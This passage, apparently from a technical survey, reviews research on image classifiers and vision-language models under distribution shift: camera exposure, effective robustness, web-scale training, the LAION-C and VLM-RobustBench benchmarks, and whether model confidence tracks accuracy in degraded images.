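| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |

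Some manual exposures are so extreme that the photo loses essential detail, and no model can be expected to classify it. Even so, all four networks did worse with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting, and automatic exposure lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 54 points. Baek and colleagues point out that automatic exposure is designed to please people. Some of the shots that models classified best were so pale that a person would struggle to make out the subject, while some of those they classified worst were easy for people to recognize.

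The best setting recovered most of the loss without any change to the model. The researchers chose it based on accuracy on these same test images, so the last column shows what a camera tuned to the model might achieve. Such a camera would have to keep adjusting its settings, because switching the room lights changed accuracy by up to 18 points at a fixed manual setting.

Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a glowing screen is an unusual subject, because most real objects only reflect light. In a dark room, a screen may also mislead automatic exposure more than an ordinary scene would. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a second collection to address the limitation, with 192,000 shots of subjects that emit no light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes these subjects as printed photographs under six kinds of lighting, so they are still flat pictures.

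### Predicting shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy

On ImageNetV2, a model's original score predicted its new score almost perfectly, even though the two were more than ten points apart. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose that the difficulty of the images in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that each classifier has a skill s. If it gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is again the standard normal probability, its accuracy on the whole test set is

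Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The probit transformation applies Φ⁻¹ to the accuracy, which leaves the expression in the brackets. If σ = 1 on both test sets and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average, every classifier's transformed accuracy falls by 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. A classifier with 80% accuracy drops to 69%, and one with 95% drops to 90%. The better classifier loses fewer points only because it started with more skill. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

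*Accuracy on the Line* examined how common such lines are, using more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that a straight line accounts for after the probit transformation.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A repeated collection, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
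| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes produced a different line, as with the wildlife photographs.

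The sharpest exception is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which a model must find tumours. The shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. A developer with a single model and no labelled images from the new hospital could not know where in that range its accuracy would fall.

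The researchers traced the weak relationship under Gaussian noise partly to the noise's structure. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, while Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently. When they gave the noise the same pixel correlations as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

The line can even slope downward, so that the models with the highest accuracy on ordinary test data do worst on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when noisy training data is combined with features that have nothing to do with the correct label. High test accuracy is therefore a good sign for many natural shifts, but it doesn't guarantee high accuracy on a shift that nobody has measured.

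### Effective robustness

Like the Relative Corruption Error, effective robustness allows for a model's accuracy on ordinary images. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that drops from 80% to 75% and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The 90% model is slightly more accurate after the shift, but it has lost 14 points against 5. To separate the two effects, they define the effective robustness of a model f as

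ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f),

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x. They fit this line to models trained on ImageNet without special measures for robustness. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

The plain line for ImageNetV2 is close enough for an example. Suppose a network scores 76% on ImageNet and 64.2% on ImageNetV2, as the line predicts. Its developers retrain it with a new method, and the scores become 74% and 64%. For 74%, the line predicts 1.11 · 74 − 20.2 = 61.9%, so the retrained network has an effective robustness of 2.1 points. But its accuracy on the shifted images has fallen by 0.2 points. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness, and they consider a method useful only if it improves both measures.

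"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, seven of which were natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and several sets of video frames. Most methods for improving robustness left models about as accurate on the shifted images as their accuracy on the standard test set predicted. Adversarial training was an exception on video, where the test is whether a model stays correct across nearly identical frames. On one video set, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points more accurate than predicted, but the ResNet-50 versions were still 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

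Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and irregular. The best result on ImageNetV2 came from a model trained with 300 million additional images, which reduced the drop from the expected 8.6 points to 7.5. Another model trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. Training networks on fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to 1/32, lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. The amount of data alone therefore does not explain the gains.

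### Simulated corruptions as a guide to real photographs

Taori and colleagues also compared models' effective robustness to simulated corruptions with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, and for adversarial attacks it was −0.05. Several models had high effective robustness on corrupted images but none on the new photographs.

This seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.76 that Agnihotri and colleagues found between simulated corruptions and real bad weather. But they compared raw scores, and a model that is better overall scores higher on both. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of overall performance first. The studies also used different tasks and shifts. Simulated corruptions can therefore help identify the better of two models even when they show little about whether a training method has made a model more robust.

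ImageNetV2 is arguably an unfair test, because most of its difficulty comes from less obvious pictures and not from anything like blur or noise. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on their other natural shifts. ImageNet-ES allows a closer comparison, since light and camera settings cause the defects that ImageNet-C imitates. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 in several ways and tested it on matching parts of both benchmarks.

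| Fine-tuning images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Basic colour changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same, with AugMix and DeepAugment | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| The same, with real shots from the test room | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training a ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment raised its score by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but lowered it by 1.3 points on real camera shots. The drop may be partly due to chance, but there was no sign of the ImageNet-C gain on the real shots. Training on real shots improved both scores, although those shots came from the same room and camera as the test. Another ResNet-50 trained with the two methods scored 11 points higher than a standard one across the manual camera settings, but it had also been trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, so the improvement may not be due to the methods.

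Results on other photographs are mixed. AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 2.2% to 3.8%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Simulated changes can therefore prepare a model for some natural shifts, but Taori and colleagues found no single corruption that consistently predicted which shifts.

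Networks of that period also did worse on unaltered photographs, even after researchers accounted for how the photographs were selected and labelled, so the case that models lose accuracy under natural shift no longer depends on simulation. ImageNet-C is still useful for isolating how one defect, such as blur, affects a model. But a better score on it is weak evidence that a new training method will help with a new camera or place, and developers who need that assurance have to test on photographs from that camera or place.

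## Have larger models and web-scale training removed the problem?

Most of the networks in the earlier tests learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs or from smaller collections. Since 2021, developers have trained vision models on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, and these models lose much less accuracy on the tests that ResNet-50 failed. Researchers disagree about why. The newer models may handle unfamiliar images better, or their training images may include so much fog, blur and compression that the test images are no longer unfamiliar.

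### CLIP and the source of its robustness

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text. Its training objective, called a contrastive loss, trains an image network and a text network together so that the features of a picture match those of its own caption better than those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match.

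*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco et al., 2022) reports that CLIP models lose about 6 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose 12. CLIP also loses much less accuracy than earlier models on many other shifts.

CLIP differed from those models in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of training images, the captions in training, the descriptions in testing, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out the number of images because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random fraction of a dataset does not change effective robustness.

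To separate the effect of the captions from that of the images, the researchers needed photographs with both captions and class labels. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, and this text included the class name in 94% of cases. They then trained some networks on the images and captions, as CLIP was trained, and others on the same images with class labels. The CLIP-style networks roughly followed the same line as other ImageNet models, so captions alone added little or no robustness.

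The researchers also trained a network without a language model on a more varied collection, YFCC-15M. They first trained it on the images alone, then labelled images by searching their captions for the names of ImageNet classes. This network was about as accurate as one trained with CLIP's method. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of its training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

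These experiments used much weaker models than the original CLIP. The best network trained on the recovered captions was only 31.5% accurate on ImageNet, and a factor that makes no difference at that accuracy might still matter in a stronger model. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

Adapting a model can also reduce its robustness. Fang and colleagues cite an experiment in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. A hospital that fine-tunes a robust model on its own scans may therefore make it less robust.

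### Recent vision models on the old tests

*DINOv3* (2025) presents a network with seven billion parameters that learned from images without captions or class labels. Its predecessor, introduced in *DINOv2* (2023), learned in a similar way. *DINOv3* compares networks by freezing each one and training a simple linear classifier on its output, using ImageNet's training photographs. The comparison also includes SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder (PE), which learned from images and text, as CLIP did. The table gives accuracy, except in the last column, which gives an error score.

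| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 81.7% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 84.6% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| PE | 89.3% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 89.0% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 19.6 |

On ImageNet-A, where ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, PE reaches 89.0%, close to the estimated 90% for people. DINOv3 scores about 9 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, a far smaller gap than the 40–45 points of early models. It loses only 7 points on ImageNetV2. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts an ImageNetV2 score of 77.9% for a model with DINOv3's ImageNet accuracy, about 3.5 points below its actual score. This comparison is rough because they fitted the line to models that scored no higher than 82.9% on ImageNet.

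Progress on corrupted images is similar. *DINOv2* reports an ImageNet-C error score of 61.4 for a large network trained only on ImageNet's images, about three times DINOv3's score. The two evaluations used different image resolutions, so this comparison is also approximate.

The gains extend to object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object and names it. A detector built on DINOv3 scored 65.6 out of 100 on COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same classes under six distribution shifts. The best earlier system in that comparison scored 64.0 on COCO-O.

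DINOv3 nearly matches the networks trained with text, which supports the view that captions are unnecessary for robustness. But PE still misclassifies about one ObjectNet photograph in five, nearly twice its error rate on ImageNet. Some of these errors arise because ObjectNet gives each picture only one label. The scores date from August 2025, and later networks may have improved on them.

### Fog and blur in the training data

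In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that high scores on ImageNet-C no longer show that a model can handle unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the test for networks trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Web collections are largely unfiltered, and Li and colleagues easily found images resembling all four groups of ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. Training on such a collection probably exposes a model to many images with noise, blur, snow and heavy compression.

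The same may be true of artistic style. Li and colleagues cite work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023 and 2024), which found that test sets defined by image style overlap with LAION-400M. A high score on ImageNet-R's paintings and sculptures could therefore partly reflect paintings and sculptures in the training data.

To measure how much training images similar to the test images contributed to the score, researchers would have to remove them, retrain the model and test it again. Overlap is also a less convincing explanation for the gains on ObjectNet, because workers took its photographs for the test, so they were not already on the web.

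If a developer needs a model to work in fog, it hardly matters whether the model generalises to fog or has seen it before. The difference matters when the developer wants to know how the model will handle a condition nobody anticipated. A high ImageNet-C score is good evidence that a model will work in fog but weaker evidence that it will handle unanticipated conditions.

Web-scale training may also miss some natural shifts. People tend to upload their better photographs and delete the blurred ones. Images from hospital scanners, factory cameras and cars often stay in private archives. Chest X-rays from different departments at Mount Sinai, for example, differed in ways that a model would not learn to ignore from ordinary web photographs.

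### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

To test models on images that are unfamiliar even after web-scale training, Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions:

- **Mosaic** divides the picture into tiles and replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, slanted strokes.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels out of alignment.
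- **Luminance checkerboard** alternately brightens and darkens the squares of a grid.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.

Each distortion has five intensities. The stickers hide about 66% of the object at the lowest intensity and about 92% at the highest. The researchers tuned the intensities so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance at the highest one.

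Li and colleagues took 273 photographs in each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, from ImageNet's validation images, leaving out any that contained objects from more than one category. They applied six distortions to each photograph, each at five intensities, to make a benchmark of 131,040 images. They then tested 58 vision models on it, ranging from older ResNets to large networks trained on web images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

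The researchers used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to check whether LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C. To calculate it, a network converts every image in two collections into a list of features. If the features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if the two collections have the same means and covariances. Using features from a CLIP-trained network, the researchers measured a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

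This supports their claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but both distances also reflect differences in subject matter between web images and ImageNet photographs. Models also score lower on LAION-C than on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C. Low accuracy alone is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity, because a distortion can also lower accuracy by destroying the information needed to recognise the object.

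Li and colleagues tested this possibility by fine-tuning a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 training images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines (19.4% to 90.0% at the highest intensity). The images therefore contained enough information to identify the object, and the original network failed because it had not learned to use that information. Even after fine-tuning, the network recognised only 14.3% of images with the most stickers, where chance is 6.25%. The paper gives inconsistent starting values for shapes and stickers, so the size of the improvement on those two is uncertain.

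Geirhos and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2018. Web-scale training has since exposed models to many more distortions, but an unfamiliar one could still lower this network's score by 71 points.

### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, much longer than the 200 milliseconds in the 2018 experiments, and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 icons. They could earn a bonus for high accuracy. The table compares them with a modern ResNet-50 and EVA-G, which had the highest average in the paper's main results.

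| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Average | 19.9% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

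Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people on unfamiliar images. EVA-G's average supports this, but its lead comes from the checkerboards, shapes and stickers, and it did slightly worse than the average person on mosaics and glitched images. Li and colleagues base their conclusion on the best model for each distortion, which comes close to the best person on those last two distortions too.

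The figure for the best person also comes from a small group. Each participant worked on only two distortions, so an average of six or seven people judged each one, and the best person may differ between distortions. A larger group would probably have included someone more accurate, but EVA-G's lead of 34 points on checkerboards and 41 on shapes is probably too large to be explained by group size.

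To test whether people and models make mistakes on the same images, Li and colleagues calculated their error consistency,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. Suppose that a person is 60% accurate and a model 70%. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.6 · 0.7 + 0.4 · 0.3, or 54%, of the images. If they actually agreed on 70%, κ would be 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35. The measured values were no higher than about 0.45, so people and models often failed on different images.

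The researchers suggest that some models identify covered objects from the background visible between the stickers. This helps when the background is typical of the object, but it could mislead a model when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar place.

LAION-C also offers some evidence that familiarity does not explain all the progress on ImageNet-C. Across 40 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two benchmarks was 0.66, so, ignoring ties, the model with the higher ImageNet-C score also did better on LAION-C in about 83% of pairs. Models that handle common corruptions well therefore tend to handle artificial ones well too. The comparison included only models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, so it does not cover weaker ones.

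LAION-C no longer samples natural shifts. Li and colleagues wanted distortions rare enough to be unfamiliar after web-scale training, which excludes most things that happen to ordinary photographs. Cameras and weather don't turn a street into slanted strokes or cover a dog with a thousand stars. LAION-C can test how a model responds to strange images, but its scores do not predict the accuracy of a car's camera in an unusual kind of fog.

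### Vision-language models and degraded images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and answers in text, so it can read a receipt or explain a diagram as well as name an object. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Its main results are averages over the nine models that answered directly, excluding the two that wrote out their reasoning first.

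The researchers applied 42 image changes at three strengths and seven others, such as turning the image upside down, at a single strength, for a total of 133 settings per model. To keep the work manageable, they used samples of 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mainly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which requires specialist knowledge and reasoning.

They also asked the same questions without the image, because a model can sometimes guess the answer from the text. Accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, from about 88% to 41%, but by only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, from about 36% to 24%. Saxena and colleagues call this drop the visual gain. MMBench is the better test of robustness, because changing the image can hardly lower accuracy much on a test where removing it lowers accuracy by only about 12 points.

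| Change to the image | Average loss on MMBench |
|---|---|
| Upsampling, strong | 30.7 points |
| Elastic stretching, strong | 25.3 points |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 points |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 points |
| Glass blur, mild | 8.1 points |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 points |
| Removal of colour | 3.2 points |
| Darkening to a tenth of the brightness | 1.6 points |

Mild glass blur is barely visible, but it lowered scores more than darkening that makes the picture hard for a person to see. The paper's figures for strong darkening are inconsistent, with an average loss of 1.6 points for all nine models but 4.0 for the Qwen family, though both are well below the loss from mild glass blur. Strong JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point on average.

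Strong upsampling was the worst change for every model on MMBench. Molmo2-8B lost the most, falling 33.9 points to 54.5%. It scored 40% without any image, so the altered images still helped. The drop is surprising because enlarging a picture does not ordinarily remove information. Saxena and colleagues describe the change only as interpolation at a scale of 1.5, 3 or 6, so it is unclear what images the models received. The loss would be less surprising if the procedure also cropped or shrank the picture.

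Dividing images into patches is unlikely to explain, on its own, why the models are sensitive to changes in spatial structure. The researchers suggest that it does, because stretching or resampling an image disturbs the contents of each small patch. But DINOv3 also divides images into patches, and it has a low average error on ImageNet-C, which includes glass blur and elastic stretching.

Some of the losses may not reflect real errors. A horizontal flip changes the correct answer to a question about which person stands on the left, and colour inversion changes the colour of a car. The researchers compared every response with the original answer, so a model that correctly described the altered image could lose marks. This problem affects flips and inversion much more than glass blur, which leaves positions and colours nearly unchanged.

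For many image changes, a stronger version did not cause a larger loss. With glass blur, the Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the mildest setting and 4.1 at the strongest. Saxena and colleagues found such reversals in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They attribute the reversals to the models rather than chance, because each image change gives the same result every time it runs. But results can still differ between one set of 532 questions and another, and many of the MMMU-Pro reversals are small.

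The same limitation affects an odd result for Qwen3-VL-4B, which did better on altered MMMU-Pro images than on clean ones in 74% of the settings. The paper takes this as a sign that the model barely uses the images, and the model's visual gain of only 7.1 points supports that interpretation. However, all 133 comparisons use the same clean score, and if that score was low by chance, most of the alterations would appear to help.

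### Model size and written reasoning

Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy than smaller ones. On MMBench, average losses fell slightly with size in the Qwen, InternVL and Molmo families. On MMMU-Pro, they fell with size in InternVL and Molmo but rose in Qwen. Each family had only two or three sizes, too few to establish a trend.

The increase in the Qwen family may reflect better use of the images. Its visual gain on MMMU-Pro rose from 7.1 points in the 4-billion-parameter model to 17.0 in the 30-billion-parameter model. When a model gets more information from an image, its accuracy can fall further if the image deteriorates. Saxena and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the loss in accuracy by the visual gain. By this measure, strong upsampling removed 65.6% of the image's benefit on MMBench.

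Increasing model size also did little to reduce the worst-case losses. On MMBench, the three Qwen models, from smallest to largest, lost 26.3, 30.2 and 29.4 points in their worst setting.

Writing out the reasoning before answering raised accuracy on clean images but did little to make up for visual details the model missed in distorted ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 35.2% on MMMU-Pro when it answered directly, and the version trained to reason first scored 50.0%. Under strong upsampling, the reasoning model lost 23.1 points and the direct one lost 8.9, so both ended at about 26–27%.

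### Why the results differ

Comparing the tasks helps reconcile DINOv3's high accuracy with the failures in VLM-RobustBench. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) applied the same kinds of corruption to images from many different tests. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they trained further on a public set of image questions. All corruptions are at the highest of five severities.

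| Test | What it requires | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Reading text in photographs | 81.8% | 34.1% | 33.9% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| ChartQA | Reading charts | 83.0% | 23.4% | 22.7% | 62.9% | 45.2% |
| MMBench | Varied questions about images | 83.1% | 54.7% | 60.2% | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| POPE | Saying whether an object is present | 87.2% | 72.9% | 75.7% | 81.5% | 77.5% |
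| MMMU | Answering specialist questions | 50.4% | 45.5% | 43.7% | 47.1% | 46.4% |

Severe blur lowered the model's score by 48 points on reading text, but by fewer than 12 on detecting whether an object was present. Blur can erase every letter on a sign while leaving the outline of a dog easy to recognise, so some of the loss in reading is unavoidable. Parikh and colleagues did not test people on the same images, so it is unknown how much. The loss on MMMU may be small because models can answer some of its questions from the text alone, as they did for MMMU-Pro in the test without images.

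The strength of the corruption matters too. Severe noise lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on MMBench by 28 points. In VLM-RobustBench, strong shot noise lowered the newer Qwen3-VL models' accuracy on the same test by about 5 points. The newer models may be more robust, but Saxena and colleagues also set their own corruption strengths, so "strong" noise may not match "severe" noise.

Averages hide much of the disagreement. Qwen3-VL-30B lost about 1.7 points on MMBench on average across all 133 settings, but 29.4 in the worst one. About 80% of the mild changes that Saxena and colleagues applied to the nine models on MMBench lowered the score by no more than one point. A model can therefore do well on an average over many corruptions, such as an ImageNet-C score, and still fail severely on one of them. If a device resizes every image in a way that its model handles badly, its users will always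 get the worst-case performance.

Robustness also varies widely between models. Strong shot noise lowered Gemma's MMBench score by 12.9 points but the Molmo models' scores by only 5.6 on average. On LAION-C, EVA-G was more than three times as accurate as ResNet-50. Li and colleagues also tested two closed VLMs from 2024 on a sample of 48,000 LAION-C images. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both better than the average person but worse than EVA-G. These results may not hold for the closed models of late 2026, which are several generations newer.

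Training can reduce the remaining losses. Parikh and colleagues hid parts of a VLM's internal image features, or added noise to them, and trained the model to recover the originals. Their method improved accuracy under all four groups of severe corruption on each of the 11 tests they reported. Most gains were small compared with the losses. On TextVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy under severe blur rose from 33.9% to 35.9%, while its accuracy on clean images rose to 83.7%.

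## Does a model's confidence fall when its accuracy falls?

If a vision-language model misreads a blurred road sign but reports low confidence, a person can check the sign before anyone acts on the answer. If its confidence stays high, the wrong answer looks the same as a right one. The less confidence falls as accuracy falls, the less useful it is for catching errors, and the more the system needs a separate detector.

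### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 90% on clear photographs and gets 90% of them right, so it is calibrated on them. In fog, its average confidence falls to 80% and its accuracy to 50%. It is now overconfident by 30 points, because its confidence fell by 10 points while its accuracy fell by 40.

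The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n(s)/N) · |acc(s) − conf(s)|,

where n(s) is the number of answers in bin s and N is the total. If half the photographs are foggy, and every clear one gets a confidence of 90% and every foggy one 80%, the ECE is 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.30, or 0.15. A developer who tested only clear photographs would measure an ECE of zero.

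An overconfident model can still give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. If a model were right on half of the foggy photographs, with 85% confidence in every right answer and 75% in every wrong one, its average confidence would be 80%, far above its accuracy of 50%. But a threshold of 80% would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, giving an AUROC of 1. A model with the same accuracy that gave every foggy photograph a confidence of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help identify its wrong answers.

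Developers can correct simple overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. In a two-class model, T = 2 lowers a confidence of 73% to 62%. The larger logit stays larger, so accuracy doesn't change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that calibration had worsened as networks made fewer errors, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy. But developers choose T using held-out images from the training distribution. The classifier in the example is already calibrated on clear photographs, so this procedure would leave T at 1 and wouldn't reduce the 30-point gap in fog.

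### Seven methods under increasing corruption

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of how reliable models' confidence is under distribution shift. They tested an ordinary network and several methods meant to make its confidence more reliable.

| Method | How it produces a confidence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | Uses the output of one network |
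| Temperature scaling | Rescales the logits of that network |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of the network on repeated passes and averages the results |
| Ensemble | Averages ten networks trained separately from different random starting values |
| Variational inference | Learns a distribution for each parameter instead of one value, and averages over samples |
| Last-layer dropout, last-layer variational inference | Apply the same ideas to the final layer only |

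The researchers trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They tested each method on 16 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions at five severities, giving 80 shifted versions of each test set. If confidence had fallen as much as accuracy, the ECE would have stayed about the same as the corruption grew stronger.

Accuracy and calibration worsened on both datasets as corruption became more severe. All the methods had similarly low ECE under mild corruption. Under stronger corruption, the ECE of temperature scaling rose sharply. It was still much lower than that of the ordinary softmax, but dropout and ensembles tended to do better, and ensembles had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy.

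An ensemble loses confidence when its members disagree. If one network gives "dog" 95% and another gives "cat" 95%, the average is 50% for each. To check whether the ensemble did better only because it had more parameters, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks. The larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit, but running it took about five times as much computation as running one network.

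The researchers also used the Brier score, because a model can get a perfect ECE by giving every image the same uninformative probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, averaged over the classes. For a cat-and-dog classifier with 90% confidence, it is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if wrong, so confident errors make the score much worse. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than every method except the ordinary softmax. Variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but had the best Brier score by a wide margin under strong shifts.

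In tests of semantic shift, most methods still gave confident answers when digit classifiers received images from a different collection, Not-MNIST. When CIFAR-10 networks received photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling spread the probabilities most evenly over the ten classes, although it had handled strong corruption poorly. A method can therefore respond well to unfamiliar objects and still be overconfident on familiar objects in bad conditions.

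### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of ReLU networks, a common type of network, does not fall with distance from the training data. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A network built from linear layers and ReLUs divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

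Suppose someone multiplies an input x by a growing factor α. Beyond some point, all the inputs αx lie in the same region, where the logit of class k is

α · (v(k) · x) + a(k),

with v(k) and a(k) fixed for that region. If one class has the largest slope v(k) · x, its lead over the others grows in proportion to α, and the softmax pushes its confidence towards 100%. With two classes and no constants, a lead of 0.5 gives a confidence of 62%. At ten times the distance the lead is 5 and the confidence is 99%. Hein and colleagues show that these networks almost always become highly confident far from the training data.

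The theorem is of limited use for photographs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. Fog moves an image towards a uniform grey, not outwards without limit. The proof also applies only to piecewise linear networks, which excludes most vision transformers. The theorem shows that the design of a ReLU network does not make confidence fall on strange inputs, but it does not show that confidence stays high in fog.

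For images, Hein and colleagues propose a training method that takes inputs far from the training data, searches near each one for the point where the network is most confident, and lowers the network's confidence there. The method reduced confidence on distant inputs while keeping about the same test error on ordinary images. A foggy street is much closer to the training data than those inputs, so the benefit may not carry over to natural shifts.

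### Vision-language models as fog thickens

Internal confidence is the probability a VLM assigns to the words of its answer, and stated confidence is the number it writes when a user asks how sure it is. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) measured both in October 2026 for five small open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters. Their manuscript has not been peer reviewed.

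A severity level such as "3 out of 5" has no physical meaning, so they described the fog by its visibility V, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. Each pixel in their simulation is

I = J · t + B · (1 − t), with t = e^(−3.912 z/V),

where J is the light from the scene, B the grey of the fog, and z the distance to the object, which another network estimates from the clear photograph. An object 5 m away keeps 73% of its contrast at a visibility of 62.5 m, 29% at 15.6 m and 8% at 7.8 m.

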